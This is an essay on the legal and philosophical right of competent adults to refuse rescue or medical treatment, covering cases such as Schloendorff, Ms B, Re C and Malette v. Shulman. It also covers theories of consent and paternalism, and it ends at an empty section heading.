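# The right to refuse rescue, and help given without consent

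## Consent, refusal and silence

The right to refuse rescue is the right of a competent adult to turn down help, even if they will die without it. It often conflicts with a second rule, that when someone in urgent need cannot answer, others may usually help without permission, on the presumption that the person would agree. Both rules come mainly from medicine and the law of civil wrongs, and philosophers have long argued about what justifies them. Designers of fall alarms, care robots and chatbots now face the same problem, since their products must also either act or hold back when a person refuses help or doesn't respond.

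Two patients arrive in an emergency room, and each will probably die without a blood transfusion. One is awake, understands the danger as the doctor explains it, and refuses. The other is unconscious, and nobody there knows her views. The doctor may give blood to the unconscious patient but not to the one who refused, because only the one who refused has made a decision. Their medical need is the same and neither has consented, so a rule based only on consent or only on saving life would have the doctor treat both patients or neither.

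Her decision binds the doctor because she is competent. A competent person (doctors also say she "has capacity") can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and can communicate a choice. Someone may be competent to refuse a painkiller but not to decide about major surgery, so clinicians test capacity for the decision at hand. The choice does not have to be wise. An informed refusal is one that a competent person makes freely, knowing what is likely to follow.

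A doctor who overrides an informed refusal commits battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without consent or legal excuse. Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm* reprints a court opinion with an early American statement of the rule, under which a person who intends a harmful or offensive contact, and causes a harmful one, is liable if the other person did not consent, or consented only because of fraud or duress. Battery does not require malice, so even a skilled operation that helps the patient is battery if there is no consent or legal excuse. The emergency doctrine gives the doctor an excuse for treating the unconscious woman. It permits urgent treatment without consent when the patient cannot decide and nothing shows that she would refuse.

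### The rule in Schloendorff

American lawyers usually trace both the right and its exception to the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v. Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. After some weeks the house physician found a lump, and the doctors told her they could not identify it without examining her under ether. She agreed but, by her own account, told the physician that there must be no operation, and repeated this to the nurse who prepared her that night and to the doctor who gave the gas. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumor. Her left arm developed gangrene, which her witnesses blamed on the operation, and she lost some fingers.

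Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any sane adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault (lawyers would now say battery) and owes damages. He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon must operate before anyone can obtain consent.

Schloendorff still lost. She had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that physicians and nurses did not act as the hospital's servants when they treated patients, so any wrong was the doctors' own. The consent rule was not new, and Cardozo cited earlier decisions from Illinois and Minnesota. The LSU Law Center attributes the opinion's fame to the clarity of that one passage, and adds that Cardozo required only consent, without the duty to inform that later law attached to it. For a long time it was unclear whether her story was true. The doctors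 and many of the nurses contradicted her, and the court accepted her version only because the trial judge had directed a verdict against her. Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, draws on the hospital's archive and concludes that she was almost certainly telling the truth. He argues that hospital officials knew the facts and fought the claim because their policy was to fight every such claim.

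Schloendorff was as unconscious during the operation as the silent patient in the emergency room. On her account of the facts, this did not excuse the surgeon, because she had refused the operation while she was able to answer. Cardozo's exception does not state this limit, but modern drafting quoted in Kenneth Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* requires that the helper have no reason to believe the person would have refused. According to the LSU Law Center's *Refusal of Care*, a doctor who disagrees with a refusal may contest it in court when the patient makes it, but commits battery by waiting for the patient to pass out and then treating her.

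### Implied, presumed and hypothetical consent

So unconsciousness neither cancels an earlier refusal nor amounts to consent, although people often say that an unconscious patient has given "implied consent". A 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, criticizes courts for using this phrase for agreement shown without words, for emergency treatment, and even for cases in which the person objected. Simons, who led the drafting, has since gone further, calling implied consent "too vague and indiscriminate to be useful" in the abstract of a new article, reprinted by LexBlog (2026). The phrase is too common to avoid, but it is safest to keep it for agreement that a person shows by conduct.

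Holding out an arm for an injection is implied consent in that sense. The person has made a choice, and the nurse infers it from the gesture. That inference can be wrong. Simons adapts an old case about a ship's passenger who tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, but then stands in line and holds out her arm. The nurse who vaccinates her is not liable, because she reasonably relied on what she saw.

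In presumed consent, the person has made no choice from which others could infer agreement. In another of Simons's examples, two acquaintances are camping and one falls asleep by the fire. The fire dies down, the sleeper starts to shiver, and his companion lays a sleeping bag over him. The companion knows that the sleeper has not agreed to this, but acts as if he had, because people in that position usually would agree and the sleeper has not said otherwise.

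Hypothetical consent concerns what this particular person would have agreed to, even if most people would want something else. If the sleeper had once mentioned that he panics under covers, his companion could no longer rely on what campers generally like. Simons uses "presumed" and "hypothetical" for the same category, but the two rest on different evidence, and a helper may have plenty of one kind and none of the other. Even good evidence about the individual may not amount to permission. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which you know that an absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but you still don't have his permission, and he would resent it if you took the book without asking.

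Hypothetical consent is consent that nobody gave, so it is unclear how it could help to justify a transfusion. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that it is "no consent at all", and Enoch sets out two arguments on that side. According to the first, consent is a power that has no effect until someone uses it, just as water that a thirsty man might have had does not quench his thirst. The second is meant to show that hypothetical consent justifies nothing even where it seems to. Suppose that the doctor may treat the unconscious patient because she would have agreed. She would have had reasons to agree, such as wanting to live and having people she loves. On this argument, those reasons already justify the transfusion, so her imagined agreement adds nothing.

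Enoch replies to the second argument that the doctor does not need to know why the patient would have agreed. She might have agreed from fear of death, from obedience to doctors, or because she had a philosophy paper to finish. In each case she would have said yes, and it is at least plausible that this shared fact is what permits the treatment. He also considers an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have refused the blood on religious grounds. Survival may be just as good for her as for anyone else, and she is just as silent as the first patient. If only the reasons for living counted, the doctor would have no more cause to hesitate over her than over the first patient. That seems wrong, though Enoch is not sure that the difference is large enough to forbid the transfusion.

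Enoch grants half of the point about the thirsty man. He distinguishes two things that actual consent protects. The first is sovereignty, which means having the last word on a matter that is yours to decide. When his daughter, worried about his health, holds on to the salt at dinner and he insists on having it, no deep value of his is at stake, but the decision is his. The second is nonalienation, which means not having your life run against the commitments that make you who you are. Evidence of what someone would have said can show a helper what those commitments are, but it cannot replace that person's last word.

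This explains the two patients rather well. The woman who refused has made her decision, and no guess about what she would want when calmer can override it. The unconscious woman has made no decision for the doctor to override, so only her deeper commitments could still count against giving her blood. The philosophy is less firm than the law on refusals that do not reflect deep commitments. Enoch suspects, but is unsure, that it may be permissible to transfuse a conscious man who refuses only because he dreads needles. The law does not grade refusals by depth, so if the man can still weigh the decision despite his fear, his refusal counts as much as the Christian Scientist's.

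### The unsafe bridge

Nobody in these examples has refused by mistake. For mistaken refusals, philosophers go back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which describes someone about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill holds that an officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

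Mill permits stopping the man from crossing only when there is no time to warn him and the harm is certain. When there is only a danger of harm, Mill thinks that nobody except the man himself can judge whether his motive for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly, which anticipates the modern idea of capacity. The certainty condition is harder to apply in medicine, where doctors mostly deal in probabilities, but the reason behind it still applies, because how much risk a life without the treatment is worth depends on what the patient cares about.

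The bridge example is useful because the man who is held back actively withholds consent, as Enoch notes of his own version. He may struggle and shout, but he is objecting to being grabbed on what he takes to be a sound bridge, so his refusal is not informed. C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, distinguishes defects in a person's decision from its bad consequences. The man's decision is defective because he does not know the danger. A patient who refuses blood, understanding that she will die without it, may face the worse consequence, but her decision has no such defect.

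The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built his account of paternalism on this point. Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. Soft paternalism permits it only when the choice is uninformed or not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is informed and voluntary. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's formula, which lets the state prevent conduct that harms only the person himself when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back. If he still wants to cross after an interpreter has explained the danger, a soft paternalist has to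 let him go, but a hard paternalist may keep holding him.

It is less clear how voluntary a choice must be. Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover interference that is really hard paternalism. His worry is fair, because anyone who sets a strict enough standard for voluntariness can stop almost any dangerous choice and still call the interference soft. A doctor could do the same by treating the refusal itself as proof that the patient has not understood. The time limit in Feinberg's formula gives some protection, because interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary is justified only until that is known.

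### Refused, unable to answer, not asked

Cases about unwanted or unrequested help fall into three situations, according to what the person has had the chance to say.

In some cases, the person has refused. If the refusal is informed, the helper has to stop, and neither presumed nor hypothetical consent can replace the missing permission. Some courts have excused conduct over a person's objection by saying that the person consented "constructively". The American Law Institute draft advises courts to name the real ground, such as necessity, instead of calling it consent. A refusal can still be disputed, because the person may not have been competent, may not have known the facts, or may have refused something other than what is now offered.

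In other cases, the person cannot answer. The helper then presumes that the person would want what people generally want, unless there is evidence that this person would not. The hard questions are how good that evidence must be and how long a helper may spend looking for it while the patient gets worse.

The remaining cases are those in which someone could ask the person but nobody has. In a passage that Simons quotes, Feinberg says that a helper who can find out with little trouble or delay whether the person consents should not presume it. He allows the presumption only when the evidence that the person would agree is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act averts a serious loss rather than merely bringing a benefit. Pushing someone out of the path of a truck clearly meets these conditions. The sleeping bag by the fire probably does not, since it only brings a little warmth,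 yet Simons treats it as a plain case of presumed consent. Their disagreement is about small favors to people who cannot be asked without waking them. They need not disagree about the colleague's book, because the colleague is only absent and the borrower should phone to ask.

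## A competent patient who refuses to be kept alive

When a patient refuses a transfusion, her doctor only has to withhold it. But if a machine is already keeping a patient alive, the doctor has to switch it off, which can feel much more like killing her. English law treats both as refusals of treatment, but doctors can find this very hard to act on. In the High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a hospital had kept ventilating a paralyzed woman for more than seven months after accepting that she was competent to refuse.

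### Ms B and the ventilator

Ms B, whose name the court withheld, was 43 and had been a social worker and then a head of department. In August 1999, malformed blood vessels in the spinal cord at her neck bled. Her doctors warned that another bleed could disable her severely, so she signed a living will, a kind of advance directive. It asked doctors to withdraw treatment if she could no longer give instructions and had a life-threatening condition, permanent mental impairment or permanent unconsciousness. She recovered enough to return to work, but in February 2001 the vessels bled again and left her paralyzed from the neck down. Within days she needed a ventilator to breathe.

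She told two anesthetists about the living will, but they said its terms were not specific enough to let them stop treatment. The will was also meant for a time when she could not give instructions, and she still could. An operation in March restored some head movement and her ability to form words, which was much less than she had hoped for. She asked the hospital to switch off the ventilator, and repeated the request through her solicitors on April 5.

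Two psychiatrists at the hospital examined her the following week, and both at first found her competent. The hospital began to prepare, allowing her three days to say goodbye and settle her affairs. Then one psychiatrist changed her report, the other changed his to match, and the hospital stopped the preparations. It treated Ms B as lacking capacity until August 8, when an independent psychiatrist saw her at her request and found her competent and not depressed.

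The hospital accepted his opinion, but her doctors still would not switch off the ventilator. One of them later told the court that she felt she was being asked to kill Ms B. As a compromise, they offered "one-way weaning", in which they would spend about three weeks reducing the number of breaths the machine supplied and would not increase it again if she struggled. Her chance of ever breathing unaided was below one percent. Ms B refused, because the program did not include pain relief and she expected to spend those weeks waiting for a fatal chest infection. In January 2002 she went to court.

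Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, the senior family judge who heard the case, took Ms B's evidence in a side ward of the intensive care unit. The NHS trust that ran the hospital now argued that she had lacked capacity all along, although its own treating doctors thought her competent. It said she had shown signs of ambivalence, because she had seemed relieved in April when the plan fell through, had agreed to try rehabilitation, and had let doctors clear her lungs when she could have refused and died. Ms B answered that she had been relieved to be spared the goodbyes, that she had considered rehabilitation only while other people were making her decisions, and that refusing to have her lungs cleared would have meant a slow and perhaps painful death. Butler-Sloss accepted these explanations and added that ambivalence counts against a patient only if it "genuinely strikes at the root" of her mental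 capacity.

A spinal surgeon, Mr G, agreed that Ms B had capacity but argued that her refusal could not be informed until she had lived in a rehabilitation unit and then in the community, which might take two years. He had studied patients who, soon after their injuries, asked to die and were later grateful that nobody had acted on the request, though he conceded that none of them had gone home still dependent on a ventilator. Butler-Sloss thought his advice was probably excellent for most such patients but rejected it as a legal test. Under that test, patients who had not experienced rehabilitation could not refuse it. People often have to make medical decisions without knowing what the result will be like.

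Butler-Sloss fully accepted the assessment of Tom Sensky, a psychiatrist instructed by the Official Solicitor, whose office was assisting the court. Sensky thought the doctors should have started from Ms B's competence rather than from her decision, which they could not accept, and that they had mistaken a difference in values for a problem with her mind. Ms B considered life on the ventilator worse than death, and no further information would change that.

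Butler-Sloss held that Ms B had been competent since August 8, and that the trust had been treating her unlawfully since then. The wrong was trespass to the person, which in English law includes battery. Ms B had asked only for nominal damages, and The Independent's *Case is a warning to doctors not to act unlawfully* gives the award as £100, with £55,000 in agreed costs. The date matters because the judge's guidelines let doctors treat a patient in her best interests while they resolve a real doubt about her capacity, and the hospital had no such doubt after August 8. Treatment during that period of doubt is close to the temporary interference that Feinberg allows.

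Nobody ordered the doctors who had cared for Ms B for a year to switch off the ventilator themselves. Under the guidelines, doctors who feel unable to carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will, and Ms B had said that she respected a doctor's right to refuse to do it personally. A professor of intensive care at another hospital had offered her a bed. Butler-Sloss reminded her that she was still free to change her mind, but she did not. The Herald's *Miss B dies peacefully after ventilator is switched off* records that she died in her sleep that April.

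Peter Saunders of the Christian Medical Fellowship (2002) accepted that a competent person may refuse treatment, but he disliked the implication that the trust had a duty to arrange for someone to switch the ventilator off. News of Ms B's death came on the day that Diane Pretty, a woman with motor neurone disease, finally lost her legal fight to let her husband help her die without fear of prosecution. Sheila McLean, a professor of medical law who objected from the opposite side to Saunders, told The Herald that the law's distinction between the two women was arbitrary, since a doctor with a duty of care is as responsible for what she omits as for what she does.

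McLean may be right about acts and omissions, but the cases differ in another way. Doctors who ventilate a patient are acting on her body, and they need her permission for as long as they do it. When Ms B withdrew hers, her doctors had to stop. Pretty wanted someone to take a new step to help her die, and a right to be left alone does not include a right to that help.

### How the capacity test works

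The test that Butler-Sloss applied developed from *Re C*, which the High Court decided in October 1993 and lawyers usually cite by its 1994 report. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had been in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, for about thirty years. He developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without a below-knee amputation at no better than 15 percent. According to the case comment *The Right to Choose* (1994), C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He did agree to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which ended the immediate danger. The hospital would not rule out a future amputation, so he asked the court to forbid one.

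Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages, according to The Independent's law report *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993). The patient has to take in and retain the information about the treatment, then believe it, and then weigh it, balancing risks and needs, to reach a choice. The law presumed that C could do this, and anyone who wanted to override him had to show that he could not.

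C could take in and retain what his doctors told him, but it was harder to establish that he believed it. An outside psychiatrist thought that C did not really believe he might soon die without the amputation, and could not tell whether his illness or ordinary conviction caused this. He still considered C capable of deciding. Thorpe found that C believed the information "in his own way", which is a generous reading of that evidence. When it came to weighing the information, C had a settled preference against amputation. This was less strange than it sounded, because the operation itself carried a 15 percent risk of death. The surgeon had known many patients who refused to lose a limb, and he would not operate without C's consent.

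PolyU's *Re C*, a university teaching note, mentions that C also believed he had an international medical practice. That did not count against him, because a delusion matters only if it interferes with the decision. His delusions of persecution might have interfered if they had led him to blame his doctors for the gangrene, but there was no evidence that they had. Thorpe granted the injunction and extended it to the future, so no surgeon could later amputate without C's written consent.

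The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now sets the test in England and Wales. It keeps Thorpe's first and third stages, adds the ability to communicate a choice, and drops belief as a separate stage. The Court of Appeal had already left belief out in *Re MB* in 1997, and Butler-Sloss used that version for Ms B. But the problem Thorpe had in mind remains, because a man who cannot believe that his foot is infected can hardly use that fact in deciding what to do about it. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* lists "appreciation" among the abilities that clinicians and bioethicists look for. Appreciation means recognizing that the condition and its consequences apply to oneself, which is close to Thorpe's second stage.

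The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is also stricter about causes, since people lack capacity under it only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide. Someone who decides carelessly but has no such impairment therefore has capacity. The impairment may be temporary. Whoever alleges incapacity must show that the patient more likely than not lacks capacity. Before treating a patient as unable to decide, doctors must take all practicable steps to help the patient do so, and they may not treat a patient as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

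This last principle follows from what the test measures. Two people can understand the same facts and weigh them equally well, yet choose differently because they care about different things. C minded losing a foot more than most people would, and Ms B could not accept total dependence. If an unwise answer were proof of incapacity, patients could refuse treatment only when their doctors agreed with them. The word "merely" still lets a doctor check whether the patient has understood after a surprising refusal. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the Court of Protection, which decides for adults who lack capacity, restated that the right to refuse is absolute for adults who have capacity, "regardless of the wisdom or consequences of the decision".

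A diagnosis does not determine whether a patient has capacity either. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes LE, a 46-year-old woman who, like C, had schizophrenia and gangrene. She opposed surgery on her fingers and toes and asked the doctors to delay it. The court authorized it in her best interests, which the Act allows only when the patient lacks capacity.

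### Should graver decisions require more capacity?

In *Re T* (1992), an English case about a refused blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson stated the rule that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Butler-Sloss followed him and found that Ms B's competence was equal to the gravity of her decision. The rule did not affect the outcome in her case, since Sensky placed her at the extreme end of competence, but it could determine whether a borderline patient is found competent to refuse treatment.

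One defense of the rule is that grave decisions tend to be complicated. The Act counts the foreseeable consequences of each option as relevant information, so a patient with more at stake often has more to understand. But some grave decisions are simple. Ms B had to understand that she would almost certainly die without the ventilator, which many people would find easier to understand than a comparison of the side effects of two blood-pressure drugs.

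The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock offered a different defense in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that any standard of capacity has to balance respect for people's own choices against protecting them from the harm of poor ones. A standard that is too low lets confused patients come to serious harm through their decisions, while one that is too high lets doctors take over decisions that patients could have made themselves. They concluded that the standard should rise with the expected harm of the patient's choice relative to the alternatives. Buchanan and Brock accepted that the same patient might then be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. For example, a feverish man with appendicitis could agree to surgery with only a hazy understanding of it, but would need to think much more clearly to refuse it.

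One objection is that this lets doctors override any refusal they dislike, because they estimate the harm and recommend treatment when they think refusing it would be worse. Patients who disagree with their doctors therefore face a higher standard than patients who agree, although both have to understand the same facts. The danger can influence even a careful doctor's view of the patient. C's own psychiatrist firmly believed that he could not decide for himself, but nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the risk, and Thorpe thought that her belief in C's imminent death had influenced her assessment. BioEdge's *UK woman wins right to refuse life-saving amputation* reports that a different judge, in a later amputation case, warned against the temptation to judge capacity by whether the decision seems good or bad.

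Buchanan and Brock can answer that they ask for better reasoning from the patient, whatever she concludes. A patient who reasons well enough can refuse anything, as Ms B did. This reply is fair as long as an ordinary competent adult can meet the highest standard on the scale. But a standard can easily rise beyond that. Mr G required two years' experience, which no patient newly dependent on a ventilator could have had. Borderline patients have less protection. *The Right to Choose* notes that in the English cases of the preceding few years, the courts had found the patient incompetent every time except in *Re C*. This is partly a selection effect, because nobody goes to court over a patient who is plainly competent, but the record still gives little reason to hope that judges will correct a doctor's bias.

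A more modest version of the rule would increase scrutiny without requiring more understanding for a refusal than for consent. Sensky agreed that a decision as serious as Ms B's called for the highest degree of scrutiny. Before acting on a fatal refusal, doctors could bring in a second assessor, treat the patient's pain or fever, and ask her again the next day. This keeps much of the appeal of Buchanan and Brock's proposal, because a mistaken death is irreversible and worth some delay to avoid. They would say that it does not go far enough, since some patients will still be borderline after every check, and somebody then has to choose which mistake to risk. Many patients could be in that position. Schwan cites an analysis that found 26 percent of medical inpatients lacked capacity, and adds that there is no general agreement on where the thresholds lie.

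### Does a refusal forbid rescue or only excuse the rescuer?

Once Ms B was competent, her refusal meant that her doctors no longer had a legal duty to keep her alive and were no longer legally allowed to. Someone could accept that the doctors had no moral duty to keep her alive and still doubt that it would be morally wrong for them to do so.

Imagine a long-distance swimmer who is tiring in a strong current. A lifeguard rows out to him, but he waves her away because his record attempt will end if anyone touches him. He knows the danger, but he is not trying to die and thinks he will probably make it to shore. The lifeguard should first make sure that cold and exhaustion have not confused him, just as Mill's officer may hold a man back from the unsafe bridge. Suppose she checks and finds that he is thinking clearly.

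The swimmer's wave may release the lifeguard from a duty. In *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* (2020), the political philosopher David Miller argues that the duty to save someone from serious danger at small cost is a duty of justice, arising from the direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. He denies that it is just one application of a wider requirement to prevent harm. Drowning is as bad for the swimmer after the wave as before it, so a general duty to prevent harm would still seem to apply. But a duty of justice is usually owed to a particular person, who can usually waive it, as a creditor can forgive a debt. If Miller is right, such a waiver would explain why the lifeguard may stay in her boat.

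Being released from the duty to rescue him does not explain why it would be wrong for her to pull him out. A debtor may still pay a debt that the creditor has forgiven, and a lifeguard with no duty to rescue someone may still do so as a favor. Some refusals only release the rescuer from her duty. If the swimmer had waved only because he did not want her to risk the current for his sake, he would have little to complain about if she went in after him. But he waved because he did not want anyone to touch him. If she drags him into the boat, he will say that she had no right to, and that complaint makes sense only if his refusal forbade the rescue.

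The most direct argument for prohibiting a forced rescue is that the man's body is his own. Butler-Sloss quoted an earlier judge's principle that "every person's body is inviolate", and a lifeguard who seizes an unwilling man violates his body even if she means well. She may still row beside him and keep offering a rope, because an offer leaves the decision with him.

A right over one's body cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some unwanted rescues involve no touching. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes a man in an elevator whose enemy is sawing through the cable. A passerby with a rifle could save him by shooting the attacker, but the man is deeply committed to non-violence and refuses. Many people think it would be wrong to shoot, provided the man is informed, rational and under no pressure. The attacker has no complaint, because Parry assumes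 he has made himself liable to defensive force, and the passerby never touches the man in the elevator. If the shot is wrong, it must be because the life at stake is the man's own and he has decided how others may defend it. The same principle would let the passerby shoot to save someone asleep or unconscious, who would have refused nothing.

Parry argues that people have a power to decide whether others may act to promote their good, much as they decide whether others may use their property. Once someone validly refuses a benefit, a rescuer can no longer appeal to that benefit to justify her action. This fits the swimmer well, because the lifeguard's only reason for seizing him is that it would be good for him, and once he rules that reason out, she has no other to weigh against his objection. The power covers only a person's own good, so if a second passenger in the elevator wanted to live,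 the passerby could still count that passenger's life as a reason to shoot.

Parry leaves open which refusals are valid. Someone could accept his principle, hold that a refusal made for a trivial or silly reason does not count, and so rescue a swimmer who refused help only for the sake of a record. English law does not let doctors dismiss a competent patient's refusal on that ground. Lord Donaldson held that a patient's reasons may be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

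A more modest argument for deferring to the patient is that she usually knows best what is good for her. Ms B knew better than her doctors how much dependence she could bear. But this gives the rescuer a reason to defer only when it is true, and a hard paternalist will point to exceptions such as Mr G's grateful patients. Another psychiatrist in Ms B's case, who eventually accepted that she was competent, worried that giving immediate priority to her wishes risked "depriving her of potential benefits in the future". The paternalist can add that death also ends every later choice, so anyone who values people's control over their lives has a reason to keep them alive to exercise it. The paternalist will reply to Parry that a man's life is still worth saving even if he has told others to disregard it.

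Patients' later gratitude is weaker evidence for overriding a refusal than it seems. None of Mr G's patients had gone home on a ventilator, so none had come to accept the life Ms B was refusing. Even from a good study, a doctor could learn only how many patients are later grateful, not whether a particular patient will be. A patient can also be glad to be alive and still think the doctors had no right to ignore her refusal.

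The paternalist's general point is harder to dismiss. Parry can accept that the swimmer's life is worth saving, but he must deny that its value can justify the lifeguard in overriding the swimmer's refusal. Anyone who thinks that a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal will disagree. The paternalist is more convincing than Parry about the swimmer, who would lose a record and a few minutes of freedom and could try again next summer. With Ms B, the interference would have lasted as long as she lived, and its benefit was a life that she found intolerable. A paternalist who would pull the swimmer into the boat could still agree that her doctors should have switched off the ventilator.

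## Blood transfusions refused in writing

Unlike Ms B, who could repeat her refusal to every doctor who doubted it and to a judge, an unconscious patient may have left only a signed card refusing blood. The card seems to take a transfusion outside the emergency doctrine. But the patient may have signed it years ago, under pressure, or without understanding the danger, so the doctor has to decide how much doubt is enough to set it aside.

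Most of the court cases involve Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination whose members believe the Bible forbids them to accept blood. They usually want to live and will accept other treatment, so their refusal is hard to mistake for a wish to die. They also know years ahead which treatment they would refuse, and many carry a signed statement.

### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a card of this kind bound the doctor. Georgette Malette, 57, was a passenger in a car that hit a truck head-on in June 1979. The crash killed her husband, who was driving. An ambulance took her unconscious to the hospital in Kirkland Lake, where David Shulman, a family physician, was working an emergency shift. She had severe head and face injuries and was bleeding heavily. Shulman gave her fluids to keep up her blood volume and planned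 to give blood if they did not work.

Around this time a nurse found the card. Malette had signed it, but it had no date and no witness. The printed French text identified her as a Jehovah's Witness who wanted no blood "under any circumstances" and fully understood the implications. It listed substitutes she would accept, including one of the fluids Shulman was using.

Shulman knew about the card. But Malette's blood pressure fell sharply while she was being X-rayed, and he decided that she needed blood to survive and gave it to her himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived with a church elder, told Shulman that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it and releasing him from liability. He continued the transfusion anyway. Malette recovered well and sued him.

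Shulman gave four reasons for doubting the card. He did not know whether Malette had changed her religion since signing it, whether family or friends had pressed her to sign, or whether she had understood the risks. Nor did he know whether she would have changed her mind if a doctor had told her that she might soon die without blood. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and may well have saved her life, but still held that the transfusions were battery and awarded her $20,000.

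On appeal, Shulman's lawyers argued that a refusal is valid only if a doctor has explained what it would mean in the patient's present condition. Nobody could explain this to Malette, so they said her refusal was not informed and Shulman could treat her like any other emergency patient. Justice Robins, writing for the court, rejected this argument. He held that a doctor who knows a patient has refused can no longer presume that she would agree, and has no other authority to treat her. Her refusal was valid without the explanation because she carried the card for situations in which she could not talk to a doctor.

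The trial judge had gone further and held that a refusal does not need to be informed. Robins found it unnecessary to decide that. He pointed out that Malette had refused a single procedure that ordinary people understand, for religious reasons that no medical advice would address.

Robins thought Shulman's four doubts were speculation. Someone could raise the same doubts about any card, and there was no evidence that they applied to this one. If there had been evidence that the card did not express Malette's true wishes, Shulman could have treated her as usual. Robins also took her carrying the card as a sign that she still meant it. He added that people who carry such cards must accept the consequences, so neither they nor their families can later sue a doctor for honoring one.

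Carrying the card is reasonable but not very strong evidence that Malette still meant to refuse blood. People forget what is in their purses, and since the card had no date, Shulman could not tell whether it was a month or ten years old. His case was much weaker once her daughter arrived, because someone who knew Malette well then confirmed what was on the card. Robins treated the daughter's evidence only as confirmation and held that the card had bound Shulman from the start.

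### Two signed forms that did not count

In *Werth v. Taylor* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1991), the patient had recorded her refusal more carefully than Malette had, but the doctor won. Cindy Werth, a Jehovah's Witness expecting twins, signed a form refusing transfusions when she registered at her local hospital about two months before her due date. Her husband Donald signed another when she went into labor in May 1986. She bled after the delivery, and Dr. Cheryl Parsons, who was called to examine her, proposed scraping the lining of her uterus under general anesthetic.

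Parsons first asked the couple about blood, and both said no. Their accounts of the rest of the conversation differ. Donald testified that Parsons jokingly asked whether he would let his wife die, and that he still answered "no blood". When Donald asked how serious Cindy's condition was, Parsons assured them that the procedure was routine. Cindy remembered Donald saying that he didn't want her to have blood but didn't want her to die either. Parsons called Donald's answer "wishy-washy".

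The bleeding continued during the operation. Michael Taylor, an anesthesiologist whom the hospital called in that night, concluded that Cindy would die without blood. Parsons told him that she was a Jehovah's Witness, and remembered him answering something like "that may be, but she needs the blood". Taylor thought it would be foolhardy to wake her, and he did not consult Donald, who he believed had no power to decide for her. The Werths sued Taylor for battery. The trial court dismissed the claim without a trial, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal.

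The court reasoned that Cindy had refused blood while expecting a routine birth and then a routine procedure, not when death seemed possible. It took its rule from a Pennsylvania case, *In re Estate of Dorone* (1987), in which parents had refused blood for their unconscious 22-year-old son. The Pennsylvania judges weighed the medical need against what they called third-party speculation about the son's wishes, and held that in such an emergency only "a fully conscious contemporaneous decision by the patient" could outweigh that need. The Michigan judges applied the same rule to what Cindy herself had said and signed, which is much better evidence.

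The Ontario and Michigan courts agreed that a competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment, and in both cases the doctor knew about the refusal before he gave blood. In Ontario, a doctor who knows of a refusal may no longer presume consent, and to treat the patient he needs evidence that her refusal was not genuine or no longer holds. In Michigan, he may still presume consent unless the patient has refused while aware of the danger she now faces. If the doctor cannot advise the patient, her refusal is still valid in Ontario but not in Michigan.

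The Ontario court might have decided for Taylor on the facts, because Parsons's account is evidence that the Werths had not faced the possibility of death, and there was no such evidence about Malette. But Donald had testified that they refused blood even if Cindy were to die, so a jury would have had to decide whom to believe. The Michigan court did not need a jury, because under its rule a refusal made before anyone expected an emergency did not count, however firm it was.

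The Werths were uninformed largely because Parsons had told them there was nothing to worry about. Under the rule, then, a doctor's reassurance can cancel a refusal that a franker warning might have made binding. The meaning of "contemporaneous" is also unclear. If the patient must refuse at the moment she needs the blood, nobody under anesthetic can refuse. The court's emphasis on whether death had seemed possible suggests a milder reading, in which a refusal just before surgery would count if a doctor had clearly warned the patient that she might die. The judges called their holding narrow but did not say which reading they meant.

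American courts disagreed on this. Denise Nicoleau, a Jehovah's Witness on Long Island, also hemorrhaged after giving birth and objected to blood. A lower court quickly ordered a transfusion without a full hearing. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Jehovah's Witness*, New York's highest court ruled in January 1990 that her wishes should have been respected.

### A refusal that may be someone else's

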